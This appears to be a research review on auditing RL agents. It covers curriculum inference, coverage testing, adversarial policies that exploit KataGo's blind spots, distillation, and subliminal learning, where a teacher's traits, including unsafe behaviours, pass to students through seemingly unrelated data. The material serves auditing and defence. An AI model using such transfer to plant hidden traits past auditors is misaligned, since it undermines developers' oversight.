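On household tasks, agents that started training with a library of 55 hints scored 70.2 percent without hints at the end, while agents that started with none scored 80.7 percent. Early reliance on hints is a natural explanation, but Shi and colleagues don't call it the only cause. The two groups also had different limits on the number of hints, 80 and 30, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting library. Shi and colleagues also don't claim that every hint had become useless by the end of training.

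### A Pac-Man agent with a known curriculum

A method for inferring training order is only worth trusting if it works on agents whose training history is known. *Where It Breaks* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a suitable case, a language model trained on a seven-stage curriculum to play Pac-Man from text descriptions of the maze. From update 250, the model practised mostly on stage 7, with a little practice on stage 6 and none on earlier stages. The last two columns give the number of games won out of 96 on mazes set aside for testing.

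| Stage | Maze size | Ghosts | Pellets | Wins at update 249 | Wins at update 335 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 7 | 1 | 9 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 | 9 × 9 | 1 | 36 | 96 | 96 |
| 3 | 11 × 11 | 1 | 50 | 80 | 79 |
| 4 | 11 × 11 | 2 | 50 | 91 | 96 |
| 5 | 13 × 13 | 2 | 80 | 83 | 96 |
| 6 | 15 × 15 | 2 | 118 | 79 | 90 |
| 7 | 15 × 15 | 4 | 118 | 57 | 78 |

Suppose an auditor saw only the last column and guessed that the agent had learned its best stages first. That guess puts 12 of the 21 pairs of stages in the right order and 3 in the wrong order, and leaves 6 tied. But the stages also get harder, so an agent that had practised all seven together might produce much the same ranking. The three mistakes all involve stage 3, which the agent plays worse than stages 4, 5 and 6. Recent forgetting isn't the reason, because the agent won only one game fewer on stage 3 after stage 7 began.

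The agent improved at stages 4 and 5 even after it stopped practising them, presumably because what it learned in stage 7 carried over. This improvement is hard to explain with any theory in which unused skills fade.

Stage 7 also changed the start states. The developers asked for 80 percent of episodes to restart from positions saved shortly before the agent lost a life. In one batch from a separate run, 132 restarts on stage 7 came from only eleven saved positions, and 96 of those restarts began with at most 15 of the 118 pellets left. In the next batch, the agent won 114 of 120 restarted games but only 16 of 36 games from the normal start. An auditor who noticed this gap might correctly suspect that training episodes had often begun near the end of the game, but the gap alone can't establish this because a nearly finished game is easier for any agent.

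The timing of the test also matters. In one run, wins on stage 7 fell from 77 at update 270 to 27 at update 305, then rose to 61 five updates later. Differences of that size could easily hide any trace of the curriculum.

Wang and colleagues wanted to learn how to train such agents, and they didn't train any on the same stages in a different order. Without that comparison, we can't tell how unusual these results would be under another curriculum.

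### How forgetting and rehearsal blur the order

A toy model helps explain why the order of training stages is hard to infer. Suppose each update on a stage adds 1 to that stage's trace, and every trace shrinks by 1 percent per update. *Rehearsal* means returning to an earlier stage during a later one. The second row assumes that 3 updates in 16 go to rehearsal, the share the Pac-Man developers set aside for it.

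| Training | Trace of earlier stage | Trace of later stage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 updates on each stage in turn | 23 | 63 |
| The same, with rehearsal | 35 | 52 |
| The same, with rehearsal and then 300 updates split evenly | 49 | 50 |
| 300 updates on the earlier stage, then 20 on the later | 78 | 18 |

Rehearsal narrows the difference, and mixed practice almost removes it. In the last row, an auditor who assumed the stronger trace was the more recent one would get the order backwards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect the same reversal in their model if a long stage comes before a very short one.

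Real traces can last longer than the toy model predicts. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, the probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63 percent accuracy, and most of the decline came in the first few passes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the distinction persists because it does no harm. A weaker signal, which identified the stage containing a particular question with about 60 percent accuracy, disappeared. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a small model for ten passes, reshuffling the data each time, and could generally still detect the data order used in each of the last four or five passes.

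Early training can also leave the stronger mark on behaviour, as with the climbing robot or agents with a primacy bias.

### A test on agents with known curricula

An auditor can train agents under known curricula to find out how much of the order survives in their behaviour. The stages should be equally difficult, so that the auditor doesn't mistake effects of difficulty for effects of order. A maze with three identical arms would work if each stage placed the starts and the goal in a different arm. The auditor trains eight agents on each of the six possible orders, using different seeds and the same number of episodes in every arm.

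Half of the 48 agents are used to fit a classifier that predicts the order of learning from returns, action probabilities and, where available, activations in each arm, and the other 24 are used to test it. Guessing would get four of the 24 orders right on average, and eight or more only about 4 percent of the time.

The auditor then repeats the experiment with rehearsal, with stages of unequal length, and with a balanced block of practice at the end, like the one Rubruck and colleagues used. If accuracy drops to chance under one of these conditions, the auditor shouldn't claim to infer the curriculum of an agent that may have been trained that way.

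Realistic curricula are harder to rearrange. The Pac-Man developers couldn't have started with stage 7, because the untrained model won none of its 96 games there and so had no successes to learn from. But they could swap neighbouring stages. Training several agents with stages 3 and 4 swapped would help show whether the weak result on stage 3 comes from its place in the curriculum or from its mazes.

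## Finding the situations an agent never learned to handle

An auditor who can't work out an agent's curriculum may still find the situations that training neglected. One way is *coverage testing*, which engineers also use to check computer chips. The auditor divides the possible states into classes, runs the agent from its usual starting states, and notes which classes it reaches. The auditor then starts the agent in each of the other classes and records where it fails.

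These runs show where the finished agent goes, which may differ from where it went during training. An agent that explored widely at first may now follow a single route. A class of situations that the agent never reaches in these runs is therefore only a possible gap in its exploration during training.

### Four rooms and a charger

A robot has to reach a charger in a central hall. Four identical rooms open onto the hall, and a quarter turn of the building maps each room onto the next, so starting in any room is equivalent to starting in any other. The robot usually starts in the north room, and in 100 runs it never enters another room. An auditor then starts it 50 times in each room and later obtains the training log.

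| Room | Finished agent goes there | Charger reached, out of 50 starts | Training steps in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | 50 | 60,000 |
| East | No | 47 | 0 |
| South | No | 6 | 0 |
| West | No | 8 | 20,000 |

The rooms illustrate four different cases:

- **Visited and handled (north).** The robot practised here and succeeds.
- **Unvisited but handled (east).** Training never came here, but the network carried over what it learned in the north room.
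- **Unvisited and failing (south).** Only this is an exploration gap that matters for competence.
- **Visited but failing (west).** The robot had plenty of practice here, so the failure needs another explanation. It may have forgotten the skill, or its network may have been slow to learn by the time it arrived.

Without the log, the failures in the south and west rooms look alike. An auditor who blamed both on missing experience would be wrong about one and might recommend the wrong repair. In experiments, agents' performance has not always matched their experience. One of the controllers that Razin and colleagues analysed coped fairly well from start states it had never seen, and some of Chung and colleagues' bandit agents settled on a worse arm in a state they visited at every step.

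A conclusion that the agent can handle a situation is also provisional. If it succeeds in all 50 of 50 random starts, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An agent can also act capably in a state while heading for the wrong target, and detecting that requires a different kind of test.

### How the grouping changes the answer

Suppose all three failures in the east room began in the same corner. If the auditor treats each room as one class, the east room looks fine, but dividing the rooms into quarters reveals a small region where the robot always fails. The result of a coverage test therefore depends on how the auditor divides situations into classes, and no division is neutral.

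Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, grouped states by the agent's own estimates. Let Q(s,a) be the return the agent expects from action a in state s. Two states belong to the same *abstract state* if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁,a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂,a)/d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and d is the width of the buckets into which the estimates fall. In the T-maze cell just left of the junction, accurate estimates are 0.9 for going left and about 0.73 for going right. With d = 0.1, these fall into buckets 9 and 8. At the junction, both actions are in bucket 9, and in the cell just right of it, the buckets are 8 and 9, so the three cells are in different classes. With d = 0.5, all these estimates fall into bucket 2, so the cells are in one class. An auditor who had only seen the agent go left would then count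 the right arm as covered.

Zolfagharian and colleagues had about 250,000 distinct states from an agent trained on Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task. The number of classes depended heavily on d.

| Bucket width d | Abstract states in Cart-Pole |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 |
| 0.1 | 15,206 |
| 1 | 1,035 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 100 | 4 |

With the narrowest buckets, most states have a bucket to themselves, so almost any new run would probably appear to reach unexplored states, while the widest buckets group so many states together that hardly any new ones are left to find. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose the width that best helped a classifier predict failures. This was 1 for Cart-Pole and 500 for Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

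They then ran the agents further and counted the abstract states that were missing from their data. On average, they found 8 new states against 93 known ones in Mountain Car (about 9 percent) and 209 against 1,035 in Cart-Pole (about 20 percent). The higher percentage doesn't show that the Cart-Pole agent had explored less, because the two tasks used different bucket widths, and another choice could have reversed the order. A state also counted as new if it was absent from about 2,000 sampled episodes per task, some from training and most from the finished agent, so the agent may have visited it during training in an episode outside the sample.

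Grouping states by the agent's estimates can also hide gaps from an auditor. If an agent mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, its estimates are similar in both, so the unfamiliar situation is placed in a class that already counts as covered. Grouping by physical features such as position and speed avoids this, but there may be too many features to divide into a manageable number of classes.

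Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured coverage by compressing the states to points on a plane, using a method that keeps similar states close together. Kusari then divided the plane into a grid and defined coverage as the share of cells that contain at least one point. On Cart-Pole, gaps were still visible after 600 training episodes. When Kusari changed the start states to favour unexplored regions, coverage after 1,000 episodes rose by 19.5 percent and reward by 42.3 percent, averaged over 50 runs.

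The user chooses the grid cell size, so this measure has the same problem as the bucket width. Its grid also spans only the states seen so far, so a region that training never came near doesn't appear as a gap. Kusari calls the measure "pseudo-coverage" because higher values are better but none indicates complete coverage.

### Getting the agent into a neglected state

In a simulator, the auditor can often place the agent anywhere, but some placements may be impossible to reach in practice. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They ran the agent, paused it at a random moment, used a second, exploratory policy to steer it somewhere new, and then handed back control. Every state reached this way can be reached by some sequence of actions.

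They tried this on a grid of four connected rooms. The agent had trained from a start in one room. It usually succeeded from there and usually failed from another, which makes it a real example of the robot in the south room. The researchers tested whether videos of the agent helped people predict its behaviour in the unfamiliar room. People who had watched it start from varied places picked its true behaviour from three options 36 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Those who had watched only runs from the familiar room were right 4 or 15 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the runs. This is worse than guessing, so the videos had misled them. In a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the type of video made no significant difference. An auditor should therefore count failures from the new starts instead of relying on an impression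 of how the agent behaves.

The auditor must also check that success is possible from each start. Zolfagharian and colleagues extracted rules describing when their Cart-Pole agent failed. In one rule, the cart is near the right end of the track and the pole is leaning steeply to the right. The agent then has to push right to save the pole, which takes the cart off the end. Any mistake came earlier, so an auditor who started the agent in that position would learn nothing about its training.

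### Where to test first

Most realistic tasks have too many classes to test them all. The auditor needs some way of deciding where failures are likely.

Zolfagharian and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for failing episodes, much as *How You Act Tells a Lot* used one to search for floor plans. The algorithm spliced together episodes that passed through the same abstract state, altered some at random, and kept those with low reward, a high predicted chance of failure or uncertain choices of action. The agents failed often, and the gains over random testing were modest. With the same number of test episodes, the algorithm found 2,367 failures in Cart-Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 in Mountain Car, compared with 390.

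A well-trained agent is harder to test because its failures are rare and its rewards are almost always high. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) presents PRT, a method for testing such agents. Each test is a starting configuration, and the tester doesn't interfere after the start. Tests are chosen using only a person's judgement, based on the task description, of which starts are hardest, without using the agent's rewards, states or actions. In Cart-Pole, the hardest starts have the most extreme positions, speeds and angles. In Mountain Car, the hardest start is near the bottom of the valley with no speed.

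PRT begins near the hardest values and places each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones. Suppose a start has a single setting between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at 1, the farthest untested value, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The one after that is at 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. This rule favours the ends of the range, so if the hardest value is in the middle, PRT rearranges the range so that value comes first. With several settings, PRT chooses them one at a time, because finding the farthest point in many dimensions is too slow.

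The even spacing matters because an agent may pass the hardest cases and still fail easier ones, as happened in earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite. Once the agent has passed the hard cases, the tester no longer knows where to look. But failures often cluster, so the agent will probably pass from a start close to one it has already passed, and is more likely to fail from a distant one. Spreading the tests evenly also ensures that no large region goes untested.

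The study used four trained agents, each of which failed in fewer than 0.3 percent of random starts. Their tasks were Cart-Pole, Mountain Car, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and walking with a simulated human body (Humanoid). The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Agent | Random testing | PRT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 492 | 63 | 87% |
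| Lunar Lander | 533 | 70 | 87% |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 444 | 80% |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 525 | 58% |

MDPFuzz, an alternative method guided mainly by rewards, needed only 96 tests in Mountain Car, where the failures lay some distance from the predicted spot and the low rewards around them guided the search. In Cart-Pole, where every successful run earns a reward of exactly 500, it needed 2,341 tests, far more than random testing.

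Lin and colleagues also trained agents on three of the tasks, using eight learning algorithms in total, and mapped where each agent failed. Some failures formed solid blocks in the regions they had predicted to be hard, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. Others were isolated points elsewhere, which PRT found only because of its even spacing. An auditor can learn little about any one agent's training from the blocks, because when every agent fails in the same place, the likely reason is that the task is hard there.

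An asymmetric failure is more informative. In the main experiment, the Cart-Pole agent's failures were concentrated where the cart started on the left. Cart-Pole is mirror-symmetric, so the matching starts on the right are equally hard and difficulty can't explain the difference. The study aimed to find failures quickly and didn't investigate their causes. To do so, an auditor would begin by running the mirrored starts, then train shadow policies to see whether the weak side varies with the seed.

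### Confidence without experience

It would be convenient if an agent became visibly unsure of itself in unfamiliar states. The standard measure of this is the *entropy* of its action probabilities,

H(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

With two actions, entropy is 1 bit when the agent chooses each half the time, and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The measure works well for a table whose logits all start equal, because unvisited states keep the maximum entropy.

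Looking for high entropy can completely fail to find untrained situations when the policy is a neural network. Suppose a robot in a corridor chooses between left and right, and the logit for left exceeds the logit for right by twice the robot's distance in metres from a wall. Training covered distances up to 1 metre. At 1 metre, the gap is 2, so the robot goes left 88 percent of the time and the entropy is 0.53 bits. At 3 metres, the gap is 6, so it goes left 99.8 percent of the time and the entropy is 0.02 bits. The robot is most certain at distances it never encountered in training, because the network extends the trend it learned and no training at those distances corrected it.

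High entropy in an agent's choice of actions is not a reliable sign that it never learned to handle a situation. At the junction of a T-maze, an agent may still choose each side half the time after thousands of visits because both are equally good.

Zolfagharian and colleagues used a related measure, the average difference between the probabilities of the agent's first and second choices. Their search also used two other guides, so their results don't show whether the uncertain states were also the unfamiliar ones. They also report that earlier research found no correlation between an agent's reward and *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates.

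Frost and colleagues compared their varied starts with a common way of summarising an agent, showing the states where its entropy is lowest. Those states all came from runs in the familiar room that never entered the room where the agent failed. An auditor can't find an exploration gap by measuring entropy only along the agent's usual routes, and a low value off those routes may be false confidence.

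### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The best-documented case of false confidence comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It searches possible continuations before each move, and its search budget is roughly the number of positions it examines.

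Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, called a *cyclic group*, and then surrounding and capturing the ring. It won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72 percent at 10 million visits.

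KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning these games at over 99 percent until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture, so an auditor looking for uncertainty would have found none before then. Comparing KataGo with other programs might not have helped either, since human players have used the same attack against several of them, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers learned the attack from the attacker's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

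KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. Judging whether a group is safe requires counting its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. Wu suspects that the network counts them with a simple local rule, passing counts from stone to stone along the group. The rule fails when the group forms a ring, but it works in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so there was little pressure to learn a better one. Wu was over 70 percent confident that this combination of network design and scarce data was the main reason for the failure. In a later comment, on *Beyond the Board*, Wu added that cyclic groups are too rare in self-play for a program to learn them well, which leaves flaws even in cases that humans find simple.

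*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the part of this explanation about network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It still lost 78 percent of its games to an attacker adapted to it, so a convolutional network isn't necessary for the weakness. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because training only against itself may give a program little incentive to explore strategies that neither side uses. They didn't test this directly, and they acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

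### What happened when KataGo practised the weak positions

If scarce experience was the problem, starting games from cyclic positions should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from such positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This training worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that had a search budget of only 32.

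The researchers then retrained their attackers against the improved networks. The table combines results from both papers and from *Positional adversarial training*, a web page about the later attacks.

| KataGo network | Attack | Search budget | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the change | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
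| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't retake one because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker arranges the board so that this saves a group of stones that should have died. Wu describes it as a simple blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the cyclic weakness.

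Tseng and colleagues also spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games against it at a search budget of 65,536. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the defender, won 81 percent at a budget of 512 but only 4 percent at 4,096.

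Whether this is still an exploration gap depends on how finely one groups the positions. If all positions with a cyclic group form a single class, KataGo has now visited that class many times and still fails, like the robot in the west room. However, the successful attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but Tseng and colleagues found that what the networks learned about one variant didn't carry over smoothly to the next. With finer classes, training has covered some kinds of ring and missed others, and each new attacker finds one of the remaining gaps, so an auditor who marked cyclic groups as covered after December 2022 would have been wrong.

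KataGo's developers had changed the start positions before, with more success. A 2019 post on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm, describes an attempt to teach KataGo a single Go problem, often considered the hardest ever composed, from a Japanese collection of 1713. Existing programs failed at it almost completely. The post links such blind spots to insufficient exploration, and it appeared about three years before the first cyclic attack.

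For one week, about 70 percent of KataGo's self-play games began from the problem or from positions that arise in attempts to solve it. The developers supplied only these positions, not which moves were good. By the end, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising tactics human experts had found, and it proposed new moves that would turn a narrow win for Black into a narrow win for White. The learning method was almost unchanged and the network came from the end of an ordinary training run, so the new starting positions are the most likely reason for the improvement. But this was a single informal run with no comparison run, and nobody checked whether KataGo would have learned as much starting only from the problem's opening position.

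Later, for a set of KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the developers used human and other outside data to repair weaknesses more broadly. Between 5 and 10 percent of the training data used outside positions as starts or as "hints", which made the program look more deeply at a promising move it might otherwise have ignored. One aim was to improve its play in the flying dagger, a complicated opening sequence. The developers warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker when playing only against other KataGo networks, perhaps because they also had to learn shapes that rarely arise in such games. Testing a program only against similar programs would therefore show any loss of strength without showing the improvement in these rarer positions.

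## What distillation reveals and what it removes

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. An auditor can use it to turn an opaque agent into a simpler one that a person can read. Developers also use it, mostly to make agents smaller or to merge several into one, so the agent under audit may itself be a student, and some of its habits may have started in a teacher.

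### Matching a student to a teacher

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, distilled agents that played Atari video games. Their teachers were DQN agents, which choose the action with the highest estimated return Q(s,a). The researchers recorded the teachers' play, divided the estimates by a number τ and turned them into probabilities p_T with the softmax formula. They then trained the student's probabilities p_S to minimise

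L = Σ_s Σ_a p_T(a|s) · ln( p_T(a|s) / p_S(a|s) )

where the first sum runs over the recorded states. This loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only if the student matches the teacher's probabilities in every recorded state. Engineers still use it, for example in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025).

The *temperature* τ determines how much small differences between estimates matter. Suppose a teacher at the junction of the T-maze estimates 0.81 for left and, through a slight error, 0.80 for right. With τ = 1, the student learns to go left about half the time. With τ = 0.01, the value that worked best for Rusu and colleagues, it learns to go left 73 percent of the time, so an arbitrary preference can survive distillation.

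In four games, students the same size as their teachers scored between 95 and 155 percent as much as the teachers did. The tests started from positions in human games, which neither model had trained on. A student that scores 55 percent more than its teacher is not playing the same way, so an auditor who wants a faithful copy should measure how often the two choose the same action as well as comparing their scores.

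### Whose runs supply the states

The loss ignores every state outside the recorded data, and Rusu and colleagues recorded only the teacher's runs. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a nearly deterministic teacher visits few states, even if it learned during training to handle many others. The student then cannot copy what the teacher would do elsewhere. The alternative is to let the student act and record what the teacher would do in each state the student reaches, which includes states the teacher avoids but the student enters through its early mistakes.

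Czarnecki and colleagues compared these methods and a third, which picked states uniformly, on 1,000 random 20-by-20 grid worlds. Students trained on their own runs recovered the teacher's return in about a third as many steps as those trained on the teacher's runs, and about a tenth as many as those trained on uniformly picked states. They also matched the teacher better in rarely visited states. Training on uniformly picked states gave the closest match over the whole grid, but it was very slow.

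A developer usually wants distillation to be fast, whereas an auditor wants the copy to be accurate in neglected states. In a small maze, sampling states uniformly is worth the extra time. In a larger environment, the auditor could start runs in each of the classes used for coverage testing.

Language-model developers face the same choice, and a mixture may work best. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) draws each token (a word or part of one) from a weighted average of the teacher's and the student's probabilities.

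### Reading an agent as a tree

A *decision tree* chooses an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER that distils a neural network into such a tree:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Resample the records so that states where a bad action would cost more appear more often. The weight is V(s) − min_a Q(s,a), the gap between the teacher's expected return and that of the worst action.
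3. Fit a tree to the resampled records.
4. Run the tree, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, add them to the records and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weights matter because agreement with the teacher can be a poor measure of how much reward a policy earns. Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor where a policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher at every step but one and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right earns nearly the maximum despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

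Suppose an auditor extracts this tree from an agent in the T-maze:

- In the stem, go up.
- In the crossbar, two or more cells right of the junction, go right.
- Anywhere else in the crossbar, go left.

A symmetric agent would switch direction at the junction, but this one switches between the first and second cells to the right of it. The tree therefore differs from its mirror image at the junction and at the cell on either side. Of the agent's choices in these three cells, only the one just right of the junction lowers its return. Two cells out, the agent does as well on the right as on the left. The comparison shows the auditor where the asymmetry begins and ends, but not what caused it.

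This works only if the auditor's data include the right arm. Runs that start at the foot of the stem never go there, and a tree fitted to them would output "go left" everywhere in the crossbar. It would match the agent's action in every recorded state but give the wrong action in the cell two steps to the right. Even if 1 percent of the records came from the right arm, split evenly between its first two cells, the same tree would match the agent 99.5 percent of the time overall but 50 percent of the time in that arm. Auditors should therefore report agreement separately for each region.

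VIPER's weights can also hide the preferences that reveal most about an agent's history. If the teacher values every available action in a state equally, that state's weight is zero and it drops out of the data. An auditor interested in how the agent breaks ties should fit a second tree without the weights.

A decision tree distilled from an agent can have faults that the agent lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in 50 test games. When they formally checked the tree, they found that the paddle could oscillate and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't fail in that case, although they couldn't rule out other failures. An auditor should therefore replay any suspicious case on the agent itself.

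Larger trees are also hard to read. The one for Atari Pong had 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't work through deep VIPER trees. A computer can still reflect such a tree and list the regions where the original and its reflection disagree.

### When the agent under audit is a student

According to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the student in policy distillation is a newly initialised network, and its data usually come from the trained teacher's runs. A weakness in the student may therefore come from the teacher, the data or both.

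| Teacher in the right arm | Right arm in the distillation data? | Student in the right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Yes | Probably competent |
| Competent | No | May fail |
| Incompetent | Yes | Probably copies the failure |
| Incompetent | No | May fail |

Suppose a teacher trained equally on both arms handles both well, but by chance always turns left at the junction. The developer records its ordinary runs, which never enter the right arm, and distils them into a student. The student may then be unable to handle the right arm, even though the teacher could. An auditor who attributed this weakness to one-sided reinforcement learning would be wrong. This hypothetical case follows from the problem that Czarnecki and colleagues describe.

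Shadow policies would have to go through both stages of training. Three candidate histories for the teacher and three ways of choosing the data make nine combinations to compare, and some will probably produce students that behave alike.

### What a fresh network leaves behind

Distillation can also remove evidence that survives in a teacher's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to permanently remove unwanted abilities from language models. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

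Both students came to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. But when trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the student that began as the bilingual model learned it much faster than the one that began from random weights, which learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division took the place of Korean.

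The researchers then used standard unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted ability in the original model, and distilled the resulting model into a randomly initialised network. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had been poor. One method left 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3 percent for another, and its student resisted relearning less.

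A cheaper variant, UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

(1 − α) · teacher's weights + α · β · random noise

Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the damage they caused took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computing. On a more realistic test with a larger model, UNDO lowered general knowledge scores by about 5 percent.

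This suggests another test for an auditor who has the weights. If an agent fails in the right arm but learns to cope there much faster than shadow policies that never visited it, the agent probably had the skill once. That could help the auditor tell a forgotten region from an unexplored one. But the test is extrapolated from language models. Slow learning is also inconclusive, because it may mean that the agent never had the skill, that its network has lost the ability to learn quickly, or that a developer distilled it into a fresh network.

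### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on more than anyone intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a language model to love wolves, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. After training, the copy mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9 percent.

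The original explanation assumes that teacher and student begin with the same weights. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated data, then tends to move its weights towards the teacher's. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of this starting point the two models must share. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table covers small models from one family, and its last column includes only students whose preference exceeded that of every control.

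| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting model therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Sharing a starting model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text the students had written. Preferences then also passed between different models, and matching pairs had no consistent advantage.

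The effect is also fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, removing the standard system prompt used in training reduced the wolf answers to 12.9 percent. The effect vanished when they updated all the weights instead of using low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small add-on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found it typically absent when all the weights could change freely. But Tang and colleagues produced it that way in a small model, so an auditor can't rule it out just because a developer trained the whole network.

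Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that expressed this preference. When the statements of preference came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on much less of the preference to their students. A student can therefore reveal something about how its teacher was trained that a test of the teacher's own preference would miss.

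*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students tend to acquire preferences similar to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own, which makes it harder to infer the teacher's preferences from the student's. For example, a student's preference for one animal may come from a teacher that preferred a related one.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a trait can also pass to a student without imitation, from a judge that only scores the student's outputs. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports biases that pass through recorded agent runs without being observable in them. Inspecting the distillation data for left turns might therefore not be enough to rule out the teacher as the source of a student's leftward habit.

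### Working out who the teacher was

If a developer doesn't disclose the teacher, the auditor may be able to identify it from a list of candidates. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this with a log-ratio like the one in Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order. For each candidate, they measure how much more probability the suspected student assigns to that teacher's answers than a reference model does, ideally a copy of the student from before distillation. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

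This method identified the right teacher, out of four, for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. Without the reference model, the score failed for every student of two of the three teachers. In one student, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples. The method also identified the right teacher, out of ten, for seven public models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method was wrong for all seven.

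Deciding whether any candidate on the list was the teacher is harder, because the auditor needs a threshold. Accuracy was 82.9 percent for new students of familiar teachers but 60.5 percent for students of a teacher missing from the calibration data, where guessing would give 50 percent.

Other methods need different access to the models. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) used only the outputs of language models. It found that shared phrases were unreliable evidence of which model was the teacher, but that students reproduced their teachers' grammatical patterns. For image models, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used the student's weights to generate test images, then looked for the teacher whose responses were most similar to the student's.

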